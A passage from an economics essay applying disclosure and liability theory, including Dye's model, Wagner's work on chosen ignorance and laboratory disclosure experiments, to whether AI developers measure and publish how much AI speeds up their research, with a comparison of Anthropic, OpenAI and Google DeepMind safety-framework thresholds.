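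1. Without the duty, free and covert measurement leads every developer to measure, and unraveling makes them publish.
2. With the duty, outsiders read silence as a sign that the developer has not measured, and estimate its x at 1/2.
3. A developer that measures must publish whatever it finds, so its estimate is also 1/2 on average.
4. The developer no longer gains by measuring, and even a tiny cost is enough to stop it.

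A law meant to increase disclosure can thus reduce it from everything to nothing. The argument assumes that developers obey the duty, initially know no more than outsiders, and have no other use for the figure. It also compares the duty with an unusually favourable alternative, in which measurement is free and always works. If a measurement cost 0.6, nobody would measure with or without the duty, so the duty would do no harm.

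Less testing may even be desirable. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that can raise the value of something from foreknowledge, which only predicts its value. Foreknowledge can win a seller a better price, but the buyer loses what the seller gains, so the money spent to obtain it is wasted from society's point of view. Shavell finds that sellers acquire too much information when disclosure is voluntary, and that requiring them to disclose it is desirable. Buyers, however, may need the right to stay silent. A mining company would have little reason to survey land it hoped to buy if it had to tell the owner about any ore it found.

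Bar-Gill and Porat note that Shavell's result for sellers requires both sides to start with the same information and the seller to have all the bargaining power. Schweizer (2015) finds that when the seller does not have all the bargaining power, a party may acquire too little information even if disclosure is voluntary.

Shavell's conclusion does not apply directly to research speedups. A measured speedup may be little more than foreknowledge to an investor pricing a share, but a regulator could use it to decide whether developers need closer supervision. In that case, less measurement could be a real loss.

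The closest parallel may be *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell 2010), which studies firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. Consumers want this information, so a duty to disclose is better for any given amount of knowledge. But firms that can't hide bad results have less reason to test, so they learn less under the duty. Voluntary disclosure can still be better overall if the extra testing reveals enough good news to make up for the bad news that firms suppress.

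In this model, a firm still tests if the cost is below the average gain from knowing its product's risk. That gain is positive because the firm can set a price to suit the risk, and it gains more when the risk is low than it loses when the risk is high. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the authorities have some chance of discovering whether a firm has information, since the duty to disclose could not otherwise be enforced. The conclusion changes if firms are strictly liable, meaning that they must pay for any harm even if they were careful. Consumers then no longer mind the risk, because they are always compensated, and the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

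#### When developers already have a hunch

Developers almost certainly know something about their speedup before they measure it. Bar-Gill and Porat consider a similar case, in which a homeowner of ten years suspects there is water under the foundations. The owner can hire a surveyor to find out, but would have to show buyers the report. Owners of better houses may then hire surveyors just so that buyers don't mistake their houses for worse ones.

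Suppose a developer's staff can tell only whether the speedup is above or below 2. The law requires developers to publish any proper measurement, and a measurement costs less than 0.25 in units of x. If the audience is investors, only developers that believe their speedup is above 2 will measure it, since they expect a figure of 2.5 on average. Investors can work this out, so they will estimate the speedup at 1.5 for any developer that has not measured.

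When the audience is a regulator, developers that believe they are slow will measure and those that believe they are fast will not. The regulator should then estimate an unmeasured developer's speedup at 2.5, so not measuring helps a developer much less if outsiders think it had a good idea of what it would find. The duty still deters measurement by the developers a regulator would most like to hear about, and the regulator cannot tell whether one of them has a speedup of 2.1 or 2.9.

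### Loose and coarse measurements

A developer could also measure badly on purpose. DeMarzo and colleagues show that this rarely benefits the developer if outsiders can't see which method it used until it publishes a result. Suppose two equally accurate methods cost the same, but one yields a usable figure half the time and the other 90% of the time. If outsiders expect the less reliable method, they estimate a silent developer's speedup at 1.83. A developer that secretly switches to the better method is more likely to have good news to publish, and outsiders still estimate 1.83 when it stays silent. Their average estimate of its speedup rises from 2 to 2.14.

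Every developer would therefore switch. Once outsiders realise this, they lower their estimate for silent developers to 1.48, and the average estimate returns to 2. In general, firms in equilibrium choose the test for which outsiders' estimate of a silent firm is lowest, a result DeMarzo and colleagues call the minimum principle. If tests cost the same, this favours those that are more accurate and less likely to fail.

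But accuracy helps a firm only near the disclosure threshold. With the 90% method, a developer needs to know whether its speedup is above 1.48. It gains nothing on average from knowing whether the speedup is 1.6 or 2.9, because it would publish either result. A pass/fail test with a cutoff of 1.48 would work equally well, and the developer will prefer it if it is cheaper or more likely to give a result. Outsiders would then estimate a speedup of 2.24 for every developer that passed. They would learn which developers had very small speedups, but almost nothing about the rest.

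Whitmeyer and Zhang reach a similar conclusion with a different model, in which finer evidence costs more. A sender that looks for evidence acquires at most one piece of good news and one piece of bad news. This holds however small the costs are, so nearly free information has different effects from free information.

Outsiders would often learn more from a tougher test. DeMarzo and colleagues show that sellers choose a lower passing standard than the one that would bring prices closest to true values. In the example above, a cutoff of about 2.08 would minimise the average squared error of outsiders' estimates. A test of whether AI has doubled the speed of research would therefore be far more informative than a test of whether it has helped noticeably.

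Coarse tests can do more for a firm when its audience needs persuading. The regulator restricts developers whose speedup it estimates to be above 1.8. With an exact measurement, 40% of developers could show that they were at or below that limit. If developers instead use a test that shows only whether the speedup is below 2.6, 80% of them pass, and the regulator leaves them alone because their average speedup is 1.8. Grossman's apple seller gains nothing from a vague label, but a developer that has run only a coarse test can honestly say that it knows no more than the result.

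Shishkin finds that senders choose pass/fail tests when testing is unreliable. When testing is more reliable, they choose tests that also reveal the exact quality of projects in the middle of the range. With pass/fail tests, the standard for passing is higher if the receiver can't see which test the sender has chosen. As reliability improves, that standard falls if the receiver can't see the choice and rises if the receiver can.

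The honest-ignorance defence is weaker if the developer could have secretly gone on to measure more precisely. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) describes a professor who wants a pay rise from a dean. The dean thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good, and will give a small rise if that belief reaches 40% and a large one if it reaches 80%. If the dean can see all the tests, the professor does best with a lenient one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass raises the dean's belief to exactly 40%, which is just enough for the small rise.

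If the tests are private, a professor who passes one will be tempted to run a second, conclusive test and hide a bad result. The dean knows this and so trusts the first pass less. To convince the dean, the professor needs a test that bad research passes only one time in sixteen. *When to Request Evidence? (2026)* raises the same problem for someone deciding when to ask for tests, since an agent may run unrequested tests and report only the results it likes.

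Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its work by a factor of 2. This was phrased as a pass/fail result, but the company also had a central estimate, so a coarse public statement does not show that the measurement behind it was coarse.

### The value of the figure inside the firm

A developer may also want to measure for reasons unrelated to its reputation. It spends money and computing power on AI tools, and should want to know which tools work and which teams get the most from them. The firms in Polinsky and Shavell's model keep testing for a similar reason, even when they must disclose the results.

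The value of measuring a speedup depends on whether the result could change a decision. Suppose a tool makes its users between 1 and 3 times as fast, with every value equally likely, and the developer can keep it or drop it. If the tool's benefit equals its cost at a factor of 2, a developer that keeps it without measuring breaks even on average. A developer that measures first and drops the tool if the result is below 2 gains 0.25 on average. If the tool's benefit exceeds its cost above a factor of 1.2, the average gain is 0.8 without measuring and 0.81 with measuring. Measuring then adds almost nothing, because the developer would nearly always keep the tool anyway.

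This suggests that developers have a stronger internal reason to compare tools and teams than to estimate the overall speedup of their research. A leading developer is unlikely to give up AI because it learned that its research speedup was 1.5 instead of 2. The figure might still affect some large decisions, such as how to divide a budget between researchers and computing power, or how much human review to pay for. But a developer could use its tools sensibly for years without estimating the overall speedup.

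Comparisons of tools and teams nevertheless produce much of the data needed to estimate the overall speedup, which makes estimating it easier. A developer that measures a lot for its own purposes will find it hard to persuade outsiders that it has no idea of the overall speedup. To stay ignorant, it would have to avoid combining the results or give up some useful measurements.

### When ignorance pays

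Leaks make it harder to hide a bad figure. Suppose outsiders think nobody measures, so they estimate a silent developer's figure at x = 1/2, and suppose a hidden figure leaks with probability q. The gain from secret measurement then falls from 0.125 to 0.125(1 − q). Even if a leak is certain, the gain falls only to zero, because the true figure equals the outsiders' estimate on average.

Leaks make measurement harmful only if a developer loses something extra when outsiders catch it hiding a figure. It might lose their trust, or face a lawsuit in which the figure is evidence. If this extra loss is L and the chance of a leak is q, secret measurement harms the developer, before counting any operational value, when L is greater than (1 − q)/(4q). With a 20% chance of a leak, L must be more than 1, which is the whole difference between the best and worst possible reputations. With a 50% chance,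 L must be more than 0.25. Leaks alone therefore seem unlikely to stop a developer from measuring unless they are quite probable or the extra loss is large.

The risk of a leak matters more to a developer that already has what it wants from its audience. With the regulator's limit at 2.2, for example, the developer can't gain by measuring, but it has a 40% chance of finding a figure above the limit, which might then leak. Even a small risk of a leak is a reason not to measure if the figure has no operational value.

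A duty that applies once a firm has certain knowledge can deter measurement even if nothing ever leaks. Suppose a developer must adopt expensive security once it knows that its speedup is above 2.2. If it measures and obeys the law, it has a 40% chance of having to pay for that security, even if it hides the figure from the public. If the security costs K, the developer will measure only if the benefits to its reputation and operations exceed the cost of measuring plus 0.4K. A duty that also covered what the developer should have known would remove much of this incentive to stay ignorant.

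## Duties and penalties that begin once a firm knows

A knowledge-triggered duty applies only once a firm has, or legally counts as having, certain knowledge. For example, a rule might require expensive security, an outside review or a pause in development once a developer knows its speedup is high. Suppose a documented speedup of 2 or more brings a burden B. Half of the possible speedups are that high, so the expected burden from measuring is B/2. A developer will therefore measure only if the value of knowing its speedup, after paying for the measurement, exceeds B/2.

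Gains in reputation can outweigh only a fairly small burden. If outsiders think nobody measures, secret measurement is worth 0.25 in units of speedup, and a burden above 0.5 will prevent it. If outsiders think everybody measures, it is worth 1, and only a burden above 2 will prevent it. If the burden is between 0.5 and 2, either everybody measures or nobody does, depending on what outsiders expect. These figures assume that outsiders can't see who has taken on the burden. If they could, a developer could no longer obey the rule and still hide that its speedup was at least 2.

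Like a duty to disclose, the rule works worst on the developers it is meant for. If staff can guess correctly 80% of the time whether the speedup is above 2, a developer that believes it is fast expects a burden of 0.8B from measuring, compared with 0.2B for one that believes it is slow.

A coarse test also reduces the expected burden. If a developer tests only whether its speedup is above 2.6, the result will trigger the duty a fifth of the time instead of half the time, but 37.5% of the developers that fall short of 2.6 have a speedup of 2 or more.

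None of this would happen if the duty depended on the speedup itself, because a developer would then bear B whether or not it measured. But somebody would have to establish the speedup of a developer that has not measured it, which is probably one reason rules so often depend on what a firm knows.

### Why larger penalties can reduce disclosure

A penalty for hiding a figure also applies only to firms that have a figure to hide. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must disclose any estimate they have of an asset's value. If the seller discloses nothing, an investigator later uncovers any concealment with probability q, and never accuses a seller who had no estimate. A seller who is caught pays the buyer damages of β times the overpayment, which is how much more the buyer paid than they would have paid after disclosure.

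One would expect larger damages or likelier detection to produce more disclosure. Dye finds that they produce less, for the following reasons:

1. Hiding bad news still pays. Suppose the asset would sell for v if the seller disclosed the estimate and for N if the seller stayed silent. Hiding gains N − v and costs qβ(N − v) in expected damages. If qβ is below 1, the seller still hides every estimate that would give a price below N, just as if there were no damages.
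2. Buyers will pay more to a silent seller. They get the asset and also a chance of compensation if the seller turns out to have hidden something. Competition between buyers therefore raises N.
3. More estimates now give a price below N, so the seller hides more often.

In the speedup example, we treat the developer as the seller and its investors as the buyers, and we multiply the right-hand side of the Jung–Kwon equation by 1 − qβ. With p = 0.5 and no damages, the developer hides speedups below 1.83. If it has a 25% chance of being caught (q = 0.25) and must pay twice the overpayment (β = 2), it hides speedups below 1.90. With a 45% chance of being caught, it hides speedups below 1.98.

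The result holds only if qβ is below 1. Above that limit, hiding bad news costs the seller more than it gains, so the seller prefers to disclose it. This limit applies if a seller who is caught keeps the original price and pays damages out of it. If the seller must also return the overpayment, the condition becomes q(1 + β) < 1. Dye notes that investors who sue over withheld information usually recover something but far less than they lost, so real penalties may well be small enough for the result to hold.

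A proportional fine paid to the state rather than to investors does not change how often the developer discloses, because investors have no claim to compensation and N therefore does not rise. A fixed fine increases disclosure because it can exceed the small gain from hiding a figure just below N. An expected fine worth 0.2 in units of speedup would lower the disclosure cutoff from 1.83 to 1.64.

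Dye holds p fixed, so sellers in the model can't respond to penalties by avoiding information. If they could, all these penalties would discourage measurement. Suppose outsiders continue to believe that half of developers have measured. Secret measurement is then worth 0.34 without penalties, 0.27 with the fixed fine, 0.20 with damages at qβ = 0.5, and 0.05 at qβ = 0.9. Fines could therefore lead informed developers to disclose more often but still reduce the number of figures disclosed, because fewer developers would measure.

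Penalties may also have the benefit of encouraging investment. In an extension of the model, Dye lets the seller invest in the asset before selling it. Larger damages then lead to more investment, since a seller with a better asset is less likely to have bad news to hide.

### How liability can reward not testing

Chemical manufacturers have long faced a similar choice. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American liability law gives them good reason not to study the long-term effects of their products. People who fall ill, perhaps decades after exposure, must produce scientific research showing that the product can cause their illness. The manufacturer is in the best position to do this research, but if it finds a hazard, it has supplied evidence for claims against itself. If it does no research, probably nobody else will, and the claims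 fail.

Wagner separates questions that science cannot answer from questions that a firm could answer but has not paid to study. Researchers would need about six million rodents, for example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals. No reasonable person would blame a manufacturer for skipping that experiment. But Wagner reports that more than 80% of chemicals in commerce had no toxicity research. The distinction is also useful for research speedups. A developer may be unable to tell a speedup of 1.9 from one of 2.1, but this would not excuse it from finding out whether its speedup is nearer 1 or 3.

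The US Toxic Substances Control Act requires a manufacturer to notify the Environmental Protection Agency if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk. Wagner argues that a manufacturer that reports is likely to face a demand for further tests or a long proceeding about restrictions, while one that has not investigated has nothing to report. The duty to report therefore weakens the incentive to investigate, as mandatory disclosure does in Matthews and Postlewaite's model.

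The agency can also order tests, but first it must find that existing data are insufficient and either that the chemical may pose an unreasonable risk or that many people may be exposed to it. It may struggle to show such a risk without the tests. Wagner cites a report that the agency had required testing for only 4% of new chemicals through 1983. A government review that year found that only about 17% of the notices manufacturers filed before making a new chemical contained any information about long-term safety.

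These figures show that manufacturers did little testing, but not that they feared the results. Long-term studies are expensive and seldom help to sell a product, so manufacturers might have skipped them even without any risk of liability. Wagner blames the law only in part. Researchers could at least partly assess the health hazards of 94% of pesticides and 92% of drugs, which the law regulated closely, but of only about 10% of unregulated chemicals. Firms evidently can test when they have to, but this comparison doesn't show whether they otherwise avoid testing because they fear the results or because they don't want to pay for it.

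Wagner (2004) adds that firms with a lot at stake try to discredit public research that suggests they are causing harm. A firm then has to defend its ignorance, since others may produce the missing evidence.

The parallel with AI developers is imperfect. A chemical company learns little from a toxicity study about how to make chemicals, while an AI developer that studies its own productivity may learn which tools to buy. The same burden should therefore deter AI developers less, at least from the measurements they need to run their business.

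### How the law responds to deliberate ignorance

Courts and legislators have several ways to stop firms from benefiting by not knowing. Each requires different proof, and none covers every failure to measure.

Wilful blindness is the hardest to prove. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a company that had copied a deep fryer made by the French firm SEB. The company hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not mention the copying. The claim required proof that the company knew about the infringement. The Court held that wilful blindness was enough, and set two conditions:

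- The defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate action to avoid learning it.

A developer that never got round to measuring its speedup has not deliberately avoided learning it, and neither has one that tried and failed. But some strategic non-measurement would escape as well. A developer that thinks every speedup from 1 to 3 is equally likely sees a 50% chance of a figure of 2 or more, which is arguably not a high probability, and it may have done nothing except decline to start a study. A developer that cancelled a study because early results suggested a speedup of 2.3 would be at much greater risk, especially if its staff gave the reason in emails.

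Under the doctrine of constructive knowledge, the law treats a firm as knowing whatever a reasonable firm in its position would have known. A claimant must show that reasonable care would have revealed the fact, but need not show what anyone at the firm believed. Under a standard American formulation that Wagner quotes, a seller must warn of dangers it knows about or should discover through "reasonable, developed human skill and foresight". A firm that honestly failed to learn of a fact falls outside this rule only if its failure was also reasonable. A developer that ran a competent study and got no clear answer should therefore be safe, but one that never thought to look at its own logs might not be, even if the oversight was honest.

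This doctrine makes ignorance less valuable. Let r be the chance that a court would treat a developer as having known about a speedup of 2 or more that it didn't measure. A developer that doesn't measure already faces an expected burden of rB/2, so measuring adds only (1 − r)B/2. If r = 0.6, the deterrent to measuring falls from B/2 to B/5. But r may be low for speedups, because a claimant must show both what the speedup was and that a reasonable developer would have measured it.

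Wagner adds that some courts protect manufacturers whose testing met the best scientific standards of the time, but that manufacturers cannot be sure in advance how much testing will satisfy a judge or jury. A manufacturer whose testing falls slightly short loses the protection, and claimants can use its adverse results against it, so it might have done better not to test at all.

A firm with a duty to inquire breaches it simply by not inquiring. American law, for instance, requires drug makers to submit test results before they can sell a new drug. A claimant or regulator must prove that the duty applied and that the firm did not make the required inquiry, but need not prove what the firm would have found. A firm that inquires properly has complied, even if the result is inconclusive or turns out to be wrong.

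If a developer must pay a penalty M for not measuring, it will measure whenever the value of knowing exceeds B/2 − M. A penalty above B/2 is enough to make it measure even if it has no other use for the result. The developer may still choose a method that is unlikely to find a speedup of 2 or more, so the duty has to specify what counts as an adequate inquiry. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2022) proposes moving tort law in this direction through liability rules that make corporations rigorously investigate harms they have deliberately stayed ignorant of.

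### The thresholds in developers' own policies

AI developers have written knowledge-triggered duties for themselves. The one closest to the running example is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated research met "if we determine" that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. Dramatic acceleration has two parts:

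- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be twice what it would expect without significant AI contributions, and twice the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly.
- It is plausible that the doubling is substantially due to automated research or engineering, and not to more staff or computing power, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

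This differs from a research speedup of 2. Suppose progress used to run at a rate of 1 and would by now have slowed to 0.6 without AI. A research speedup of 3 would raise it to 1.8, which would not meet the threshold. Under Anthropic's July policy revision, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing, however much slower it would have been without AI. The policy also distinguishes its threshold from a doubling of researchers' productivity.

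OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar for its Critical level of AI self-improvement. One way to reach it is to complete a generation of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The other is to build an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists. A model reaches the lower level, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The High threshold concerns individual uplift, not the research speedup.

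The acceleration threshold in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires that AI has contributed to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but the framework gives no number for this acceleration. A separate threshold covers models that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost.

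| Developer | Threshold for the pace of progress | What it must assess | What follows if it finds the threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the baseline rate, plausibly because of AI | Whether it believes it has crossed the threshold, in a public report every 3 to 6 months | Outside review of heavily redacted reports, and possible delays that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 rate, for several months | Capabilities of new frontier models before deployment | A halt to further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
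| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster than historical rates | Capabilities of new frontier models before first external deployment | Stronger security, and a safety review before external or high-risk internal use |

None of the three policies requires the developer to measure its research speedup. Anthropic's comes closest, because it requires the company to regularly reach a view and publish it. Anthropic also promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. But it sets no method for measuring acceleration, so a rough internal judgement would satisfy the policy. It says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize" and that earlier thresholds that are easier to measure may be sensible.

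OpenAI and Google DeepMind must test their models, but these tests don't measure how fast the company's research is moving. A model can do well on research tasks in a test and still speed up the company very little if experiments are waiting for computing power. Google DeepMind says it "may use" information about its own acceleration, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into AI research than it does. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the company's framework, judges all the available evidence and can ask for deeper study, but it doesn't have to track the pace of research.

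Critics have noted that this leaves much to the companies. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI certifies its own compliance and never defines a generational improvement. It also points out that progress could run at five times the normal pace for seven months, adding up to about three years' worth, before the threshold is met. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

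#### How large the burden is

The incentive to avoid measurement depends on B, which differs a lot between policies. OpenAI's burden looks the heaviest because its framework calls for a halt. But its threshold is five times the 2024 pace, so a developer confident that its speedup is between 1 and 3 has no reason to avoid measuring. The incentive would appear only as the developer approached the threshold, when a measurement would be most useful to outsiders.

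The halt may also be shorter than it sounds, because it lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. The framework has the same rule for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in that area, and that OpenAI was preparing stronger safeguards for its release. The rule may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

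Anthropic eased its own safety restrictions in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* says the earlier policy required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. Under the current policy, Anthropic must delay development if it has crossed the threshold, cannot yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level have contained the risk and its own protections are weaker. Both commitments depend on what Anthropic knows about its competitors, so if they publish nothing about their own speedups, Anthropic may never have the evidence that would require it to delay.

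A lighter burden achieves less when a developer crosses the threshold, but it also gives the developer less reason to stay ignorant. People who compare policies by how severe their consequences look can easily miss this trade-off.

Developers that write their own rules can also escape them without staying ignorant. They can change the threshold, although outsiders would notice if Anthropic did, because it has promised to publish any changes by the date they take effect. They can also dispute what a result means. Cotra thinks METR's findings put Anthropic past its threshold, but only Anthropic's own determination triggers its policy. A developer whose staff use AI all day would probably find it easier to dispute what a figure means than to avoid ever having one.

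## Experiments and field studies of how silence is read

Outsiders cannot see what a silent company knew, so it is hard to check whether they interpret its silence correctly. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides what each participant knows and can see what they hide.

### When buyers doubt that the seller knows

King and Wallin (1991), in *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, set up a laboratory market based on Dye's model. The asset was equally likely to be worth 15, 25, 35 and so on up to 85. The seller had a 100%, 90% or 70% chance of having learned the value. An informed seller could reveal the value or say nothing, but could not lie.

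Under the Jung–Kwon equation, a seller who is certain to be informed should disclose every value except perhaps 15. If the chance that the seller is informed is 90%, an informed seller should hide 15 and 25, and an asset with no disclosure should sell for about 29. If the chance is 70%, the seller should also hide 35, and the price should be about 38.

Ueeda (2001), in *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?*, reports that sellers hid a wider range of values when they were less likely to be informed, but that their behaviour did not match the theory's exact predictions. Sellers stayed silent in 8 of the 34 cases where the theory predicted full disclosure.

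The experiment supports the claim that doubt about a seller's knowledge leads to more hiding. But the design favored the theory, since the experimenters fixed the odds that the seller was informed and trading went on for 50 periods. Readers of AI developers' reports have to guess those odds. The design also worked against the theory in one way, because buyers earn little by reasoning well. Ueeda points out that competition in such markets drives their expected profits to zero.

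### Readers who are too kind to silence

Nobody doubted that the eight silent sellers had the information, so they can't have been exploiting such doubt. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) studied this kind of silence in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, with 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, who played 45 rounds in changing pairs. In each round the sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, and everyone knew that the sender had seen it. The sender either reported the number truthfully or said nothing, and the receiver then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high.

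By the unraveling argument, senders should report every number above 1, and receivers should guess 1 when they hear nothing. Senders reported 4 and 5 more than 90% of the time and 3 more than 80% of the time, but they reported 2 only 44.5% of the time and 1 only 11% of the time. Receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed about 2.26 on average when the sender stayed silent, while the reporting rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged less than 1.9.

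The senders behaved sensibly, since a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it if receivers guess 2.26 after silence. Senders' stated beliefs about receivers were right on average, but receivers underestimated how selective senders were. Receivers made this mistake even when participants regularly switched roles, so having hidden bad numbers themselves did not make people suspicious enough of other people's silence.

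Feedback improved receivers' guesses. When they learned the true number after every round, their average guess after silence fell to 1.90, and senders reported more of their 2s. Summary statistics about everyone's past behaviour improved guesses much more slowly. With no feedback and fixed roles, receivers showed no significant improvement over the 45 rounds.

Confusion or generosity may explain part of the error, because receivers also guessed slightly too high when senders reported a 1 or a 2. Jin and colleagues estimated these effects and found they could not explain all of the error after silence. They also repeated the experiment with 84 participants and numbers from 1 to 10. The hidden numbers averaged 2.6 and receivers guessed 3.4 on average, which is 28% of the way from the right answer to 5.5, the average of all ten numbers.

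Other laboratory results vary. Ueeda ran 16 markets in which sellers usually disclosed everything, and the number of possible values made little difference. But he also describes an experiment by Chow and colleagues (1996) with 39 markets and 201 possible values. Sellers in that experiment stayed silent about 42% of the time in the later rounds, although disclosure was free. Some buyers kept bidding high for assets whose values sellers had not disclosed. They earned less than $8 on average for a three-hour session, so they may not have tried very hard.

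Jin and colleagues also cite research from outside the laboratory, by Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, on film studios that withhold a film from critics until its release. These films tend to be worse, and audiences do not fully allow for this. Cinema-goers soon find out whether a film is bad, but each film is new, so the lesson may not carry over to the next one.

More recent experiments suggest ways to help or hinder unraveling. In *Information unraveling and limit* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025), people decided either simultaneously or essentially in sequence whether to disclose. Disclosure was nearly complete when decisions were sequential and the cost of disclosing was low. Someone who has already seen people with more favorable information disclose doesn't need to work out the whole chain of reasoning alone.

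Chen and Jin (2026), in *When Public Signals Backfire*, gave receivers a public clue about the sender's information. When the clue was favourable, receivers guessed higher after silence and senders disclosed less. Receivers could know less than without the clue, and the loss was greatest when the clue was moderately reliable. Similarly, an impressive benchmark result might lead investors to think better of a developer that doesn't publish a speedup estimate, which would give the developer less reason to publish one.

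### What leniency adds to doubt

In Dye's model, outsiders are unsure whether the firm is informed, but they account for that uncertainty correctly. The receivers in Jin's experiment knew the sender was informed and still judged silence too favorably. Readers of an AI developer's report may be unsure whether the developer measured the speedup and may also judge its silence too favorably.

We can put both into the speedup example. Suppose outsiders' estimate for a silent developer lies a fraction λ of the way from the correct estimate to 2, the average for all developers. If everyone knows that the developer has a figure and it hides every x below v, the correct estimate is v/2. The developer's cutoff must equal the estimate that outsiders actually make, so

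v = λ/2 + (1 − λ)v/2, which gives v = λ/(1 + λ)

This cutoff is the same as in Dye's model when the probability outsiders assign to the developer having no figure, 1 − p, equals λ². For example, a developer that everyone knows has a figure can hide as much from readers with λ = 0.5 as it could from perfectly rational readers who thought there was a 25% chance it had none.

The table combines the two effects for a developer that wants to look fast. A value of λ = 0.25 is close to the error in the ten-number experiment.

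| Probability that the developer has a figure | Hides speedups below, if readers are rational | If λ = 0.25 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.91 |
| 0.9 | 1.48 | 1.62 | 1.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.44 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.67 |

Leniency toward silence makes little difference when outsiders are very unsure whether the developer has measured its speedup, because silence then does the developer little harm anyway. Leniency matters most when outsiders are nearly certain that the developer has measured. Proof of measurement would therefore do less to force disclosure than Dye's model predicts.

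Leniency also creates a bias, because outsiders' errors about silent firms no longer cancel out as they do in Dye's model. With p = 0.9 and λ = 0.25, outsiders estimate a silent developer's speedup at 1.62, but silent developers average 1.49. If developers want to look slow to a regulator, a lenient regulator will underestimate the speedups of silent developers as a group, estimating 2.38 when the average is 2.51.

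Inferring p from how outsiders value a silent firm, as Gietzmann and Ostaszewski propose, also becomes harder. If λ = 0.25, an estimate of 1.6 for a silent developer implies a 91% chance, rather than 82%, that it has a figure.

### Silence about some of the results

A developer with many measurements can disclose only the most favourable ones instead of staying silent. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) compared hiding evidence with selecting the best of it in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*. In their experiment, 414 students played a game in which a sender saw the colour of an urn and some balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. An A suggested that the urn was red and a D that it was yellow. The sender could show a few of the balls to a receiver, who guessed how likely the urn was to be red. Senders earned more for higher guesses.

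When senders had one ball, they showed it 66% of the time, although the theory predicted at least 78%. When they had ten balls and could show one, they always showed one, but only because they nearly always had a good one to show. If we score an A as 4 and a D or a hidden ball as 1, the average score rose from 2.31 with one ball to 3.63 with ten.

Receivers were more sceptical when senders had more balls to choose from, but not sceptical enough. Their errors about hidden evidence and selected evidence were similar in size, but selection did more damage overall because it was far more common. A minority of senders refused to show misleading letters when the urn was yellow, so messages were more informative than the theory predicted.

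*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* assumes that receivers know how many balls the sender drew. Outsiders rarely know how many measurements a developer made, which should make it harder for them to correct for selective disclosure. A rule that only required developers to publish some figure would do little to solve this problem.

*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* examines senders who can disclose two attributes. Senders revealed more unfavourable information in this setting because they expected receivers to be suspicious of a sender who disclosed only one. Receivers did not become more suspicious. A developer that publishes individual uplift but not its research speedup may therefore face less suspicion than it expects.

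### Estimating what managers knew

Economists have also tried to estimate how often real managers withhold information. They usually use structural estimation, in which researchers model how managers decide whether to disclose, then find the values of the model's unobserved quantities that best fit the data.

The simplest version needs only the frequency of silence. *Estimating Disclosure Models* (Marinovic, 2020) explains that in the one-period Dye model with normally distributed values, each value of p corresponds to exactly one frequency of silence, so one can calculate p from that frequency. In the speedup example, if half of a large group of developers were silent, p would be 0.75. A quarter of all developers would have no figure and another quarter would be hiding one. If speedups followed a normal distribution instead, p would be about 0.72, so the assumed distribution makes little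 difference here.

But silence might instead come from the cost of disclosure. Bertomeu, Liang and Marinovic (2022), in *A Primer on Structural Estimation in Accounting Research*, describe a method devised by Cheynel and Liu-Watts that can tell the two apart using the figures that firms do publish. Suppose again that half of developers are silent and that the average speedup of all developers is 2:

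- If the published speedups average 2.33, the silent developers must average 1.67. If the lowest published figure is also 1.67, a developer at the cutoff gives up nothing by publishing, so disclosure is free and the silence comes from missing information.
- If the published speedups average 2.5, the silent ones must average 1.5. If the lowest published figure is 2, a developer at the cutoff is indifferent between 2 and 1.5, so publishing must cost it the equivalent of 0.5.

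In practice, a firm that issued a forecast last year is more likely to issue one this year. Marinovic accounts for this by letting a manager's chance of being informed depend on whether they were informed in the previous period. Silence then has a further benefit, because it may persuade investors that the manager is uninformed now and will probably be uninformed next period.

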